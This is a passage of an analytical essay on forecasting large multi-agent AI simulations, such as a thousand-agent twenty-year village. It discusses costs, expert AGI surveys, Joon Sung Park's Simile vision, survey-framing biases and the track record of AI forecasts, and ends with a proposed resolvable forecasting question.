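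Even AI that met this definition might be too expensive for the village. If a professional costs $50 an hour, the AI could cost up to $250 an hour. At that rate, a thousand villagers thinking around the clock for twenty years would cost about $44 billion.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The survey used a looser definition of AGI, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22 percent said AGI already exists, and another 44 percent expected it within five years.

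| Who made the forecast | When | What has to exist | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | 2026 | AI that passes tests of conversation, robotics, knowledge and programming | 2030 |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2026 | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work, for up to five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
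| Caviola and Saad's respondents | 2025 | A computer system with subjective experience | 2050 |

None of these forecasts requires two agents to meet, let alone a thousand to live together for twenty years.

### Eight billion people and $100 million

In Latent Space's *Simulation*, an interview about his company Simile, Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville project, wondered whether it would be possible in five or ten years to simulate all 8 billion people on Earth. He called this the vision and gave no probability, so it is better read as an aim than as a forecast. He said Simile now works with tens or hundreds of thousands of people at a time. Going from 100,000 people to 8 billion would be an 80,000-fold increase. Many of today's simulated customers also answer questions without interacting with one another.

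Park also expects that "in the next some number of years" people will run simulations that cost as much as training a large AI model. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, he said a single run might cost $100 million and take many months, whereas today's simulations are quick by comparison. The expensive runs would address questions such as what causes bank runs or how to recognise a democracy that is about to collapse.

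A budget of $100 million would be ample for the village. At the prices worked out earlier, it would pay for eight twenty-year runs with Claude Fable 5.2. Spread over 8 billion people, however, it comes to 1.25 cents each, enough for about half a day of a thrifty villager's life on the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. (Park didn't say that the $100 million simulation would include everyone.)

Repeating the simulation would add to the cost. Park says small errors don't matter much for questions whose answers converge, but for others, such as who wins an election, each run may end differently. For these, he suggests running the simulation perhaps 100 times and counting how often each outcome occurs. At $100 million per run, that would cost $10 billion.

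Park has a strong commercial interest in people believing that this is possible. Simile sells simulated customers to companies such as the pharmacy chain CVS, and Turing Post reports that it reached a valuation of $2 billion in less than six months. Even his pessimism about ordinary AI models suits the business, because he argues that they have stopped getting better at imitating people and that a specialised model is necessary. But he also knows the practical difficulties better than almost anyone. His description of what simulations can do today is therefore more useful evidence than his ten-year vision.

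### How the question shapes the answer

The 56-year gap between tasks and occupations is the clearest example of how much wording matters. AI Impacts also asks some respondents for the probability that machines will reach a milestone by a given year, and others for the year by which the probability reaches a given level. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), such changes in framing can produce substantially different results. A respondent who has to name a year for the village may find it harder to say that nobody will ever build one.

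Wording can also mislead the people who report the results. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked its panel what percentage of panellists would eventually pick each one as the best match. The institute then reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out. A panellist who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects 20 percent of the panel to disagree, would answer a total of 20 percent for the other two scenarios even though she gives them no chance. The institute has since corrected its report, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

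The choice of experts can bias forecasts in either direction. People who think digital minds are coming soon are more likely to study them and to answer a long survey about them. For its latest round, AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues, and about 10 percent responded. Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. Researchers at these companies see the newest systems first, but they also have the most to gain from optimism.

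Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. One of Caviola and Saad's respondents described deliberately doing something similar, taking 0.1 percent from a published paper as the lower limit for digital minds by 2030 and working from there. But the philosophers who proposed that figure chose it to be generous to sceptics and thought the true chance was much higher. Another respondent cited an earlier AI Impacts survey. Agreement between surveys is weaker evidence when experts consult each other's numbers.

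Experts can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. The AI specialists in the survey guessed, on average, that their group's median probability of digital minds by 2040 would be 32 percent, but it was 50 percent. The professional forecasters erred in the other direction, guessing 30 percent when their group's median was 15 percent. Respondents who adjust their answers towards the consensus may therefore be misjudging what it is.

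### Too slow, mostly

Nobody can yet score forecasts of simulated societies, but many short-term forecasts about AI can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders predicted something within six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen months.

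In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from newer results that the experts were substantially underestimating progress. In its spring 2026 survey, experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

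Some forecasts were accurate or too early. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts for a group of AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. The typical participant was a junior AI professional who expected human-level AI by 2040, so this group already believed in rapid progress. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports a median forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, which was too early. The median is now September 2027.

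Expertise may also help less than one would expect. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, which covered AI and other risks.

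Long-range forecasts are harder to judge. AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence has moved 19 years earlier since 2016, which shows that researchers changed their minds but not that the new date is right. FutureSearch notes that most of the forecasters it follows moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, and that many then moved them later over the following year. The median forecast for Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moved seven months later, from April 2030 in early 2025 to November 2030 in 2026.

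This record is a good reason to think older expert dates for general AI are probably too late. It is a much weaker reason to expect the village sooner, because the forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about tests with clear scores, such as programming problems.

### A question someone could settle

For the village, a forecasting question that states the scale, length, cost and quality of agent might read:

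Before 1 January 2035, will anyone publish a run of a multi-agent simulated environment that meets all of these conditions?

- At least 1,000 agents with separate memories share one world for at least 20 simulated years. Each makes at least 50 decisions per simulated day on average, and its actions can affect the others.
- The run finishes within two years and costs at most $20 million in 2026 dollars, not counting the cost of training models that already existed.
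- Evaluators choose 100 agents at random at the end and ask each about ten events in its life from at least ten simulated years earlier. The agents give correct answers at least 70 percent of the time, according to the simulation's records.
- At least half of those 100 agents pass a practical test of a skill that they failed in their first simulated year, although nobody has changed the underlying model or harness.
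- In week-long projects inside the world, the agents succeed at least as often as human players who have the same tools and information.
- Judges who have read about an agent's first year can pick it out from ten agents in the final year at least half the time. Guessing would succeed one time in ten.
- The team publishes its records, and three outside researchers confirm the results.

The thresholds are partly arbitrary, but anyone who disagrees with one can change it and give a new probability. Running the basic village on Fable would already cost less than $20 million, so the conditions that are hard to meet are mostly about the agents. The question allows ready-made language models. To cover agents raised inside the world, the question would also have to require that they start without any training on human writing, and the cost limit would have to include raising them.

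The village might be feasible by 2035 but not built, and the answer would then be no. Forecasters should therefore also estimate the chance that someone spends at least $1 million on a serious attempt by then. If a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to such an attempt and a 10 percent chance to success, and assumes that nobody succeeds for less, her estimates imply that a serious attempt would have about a 50 percent chance of working.
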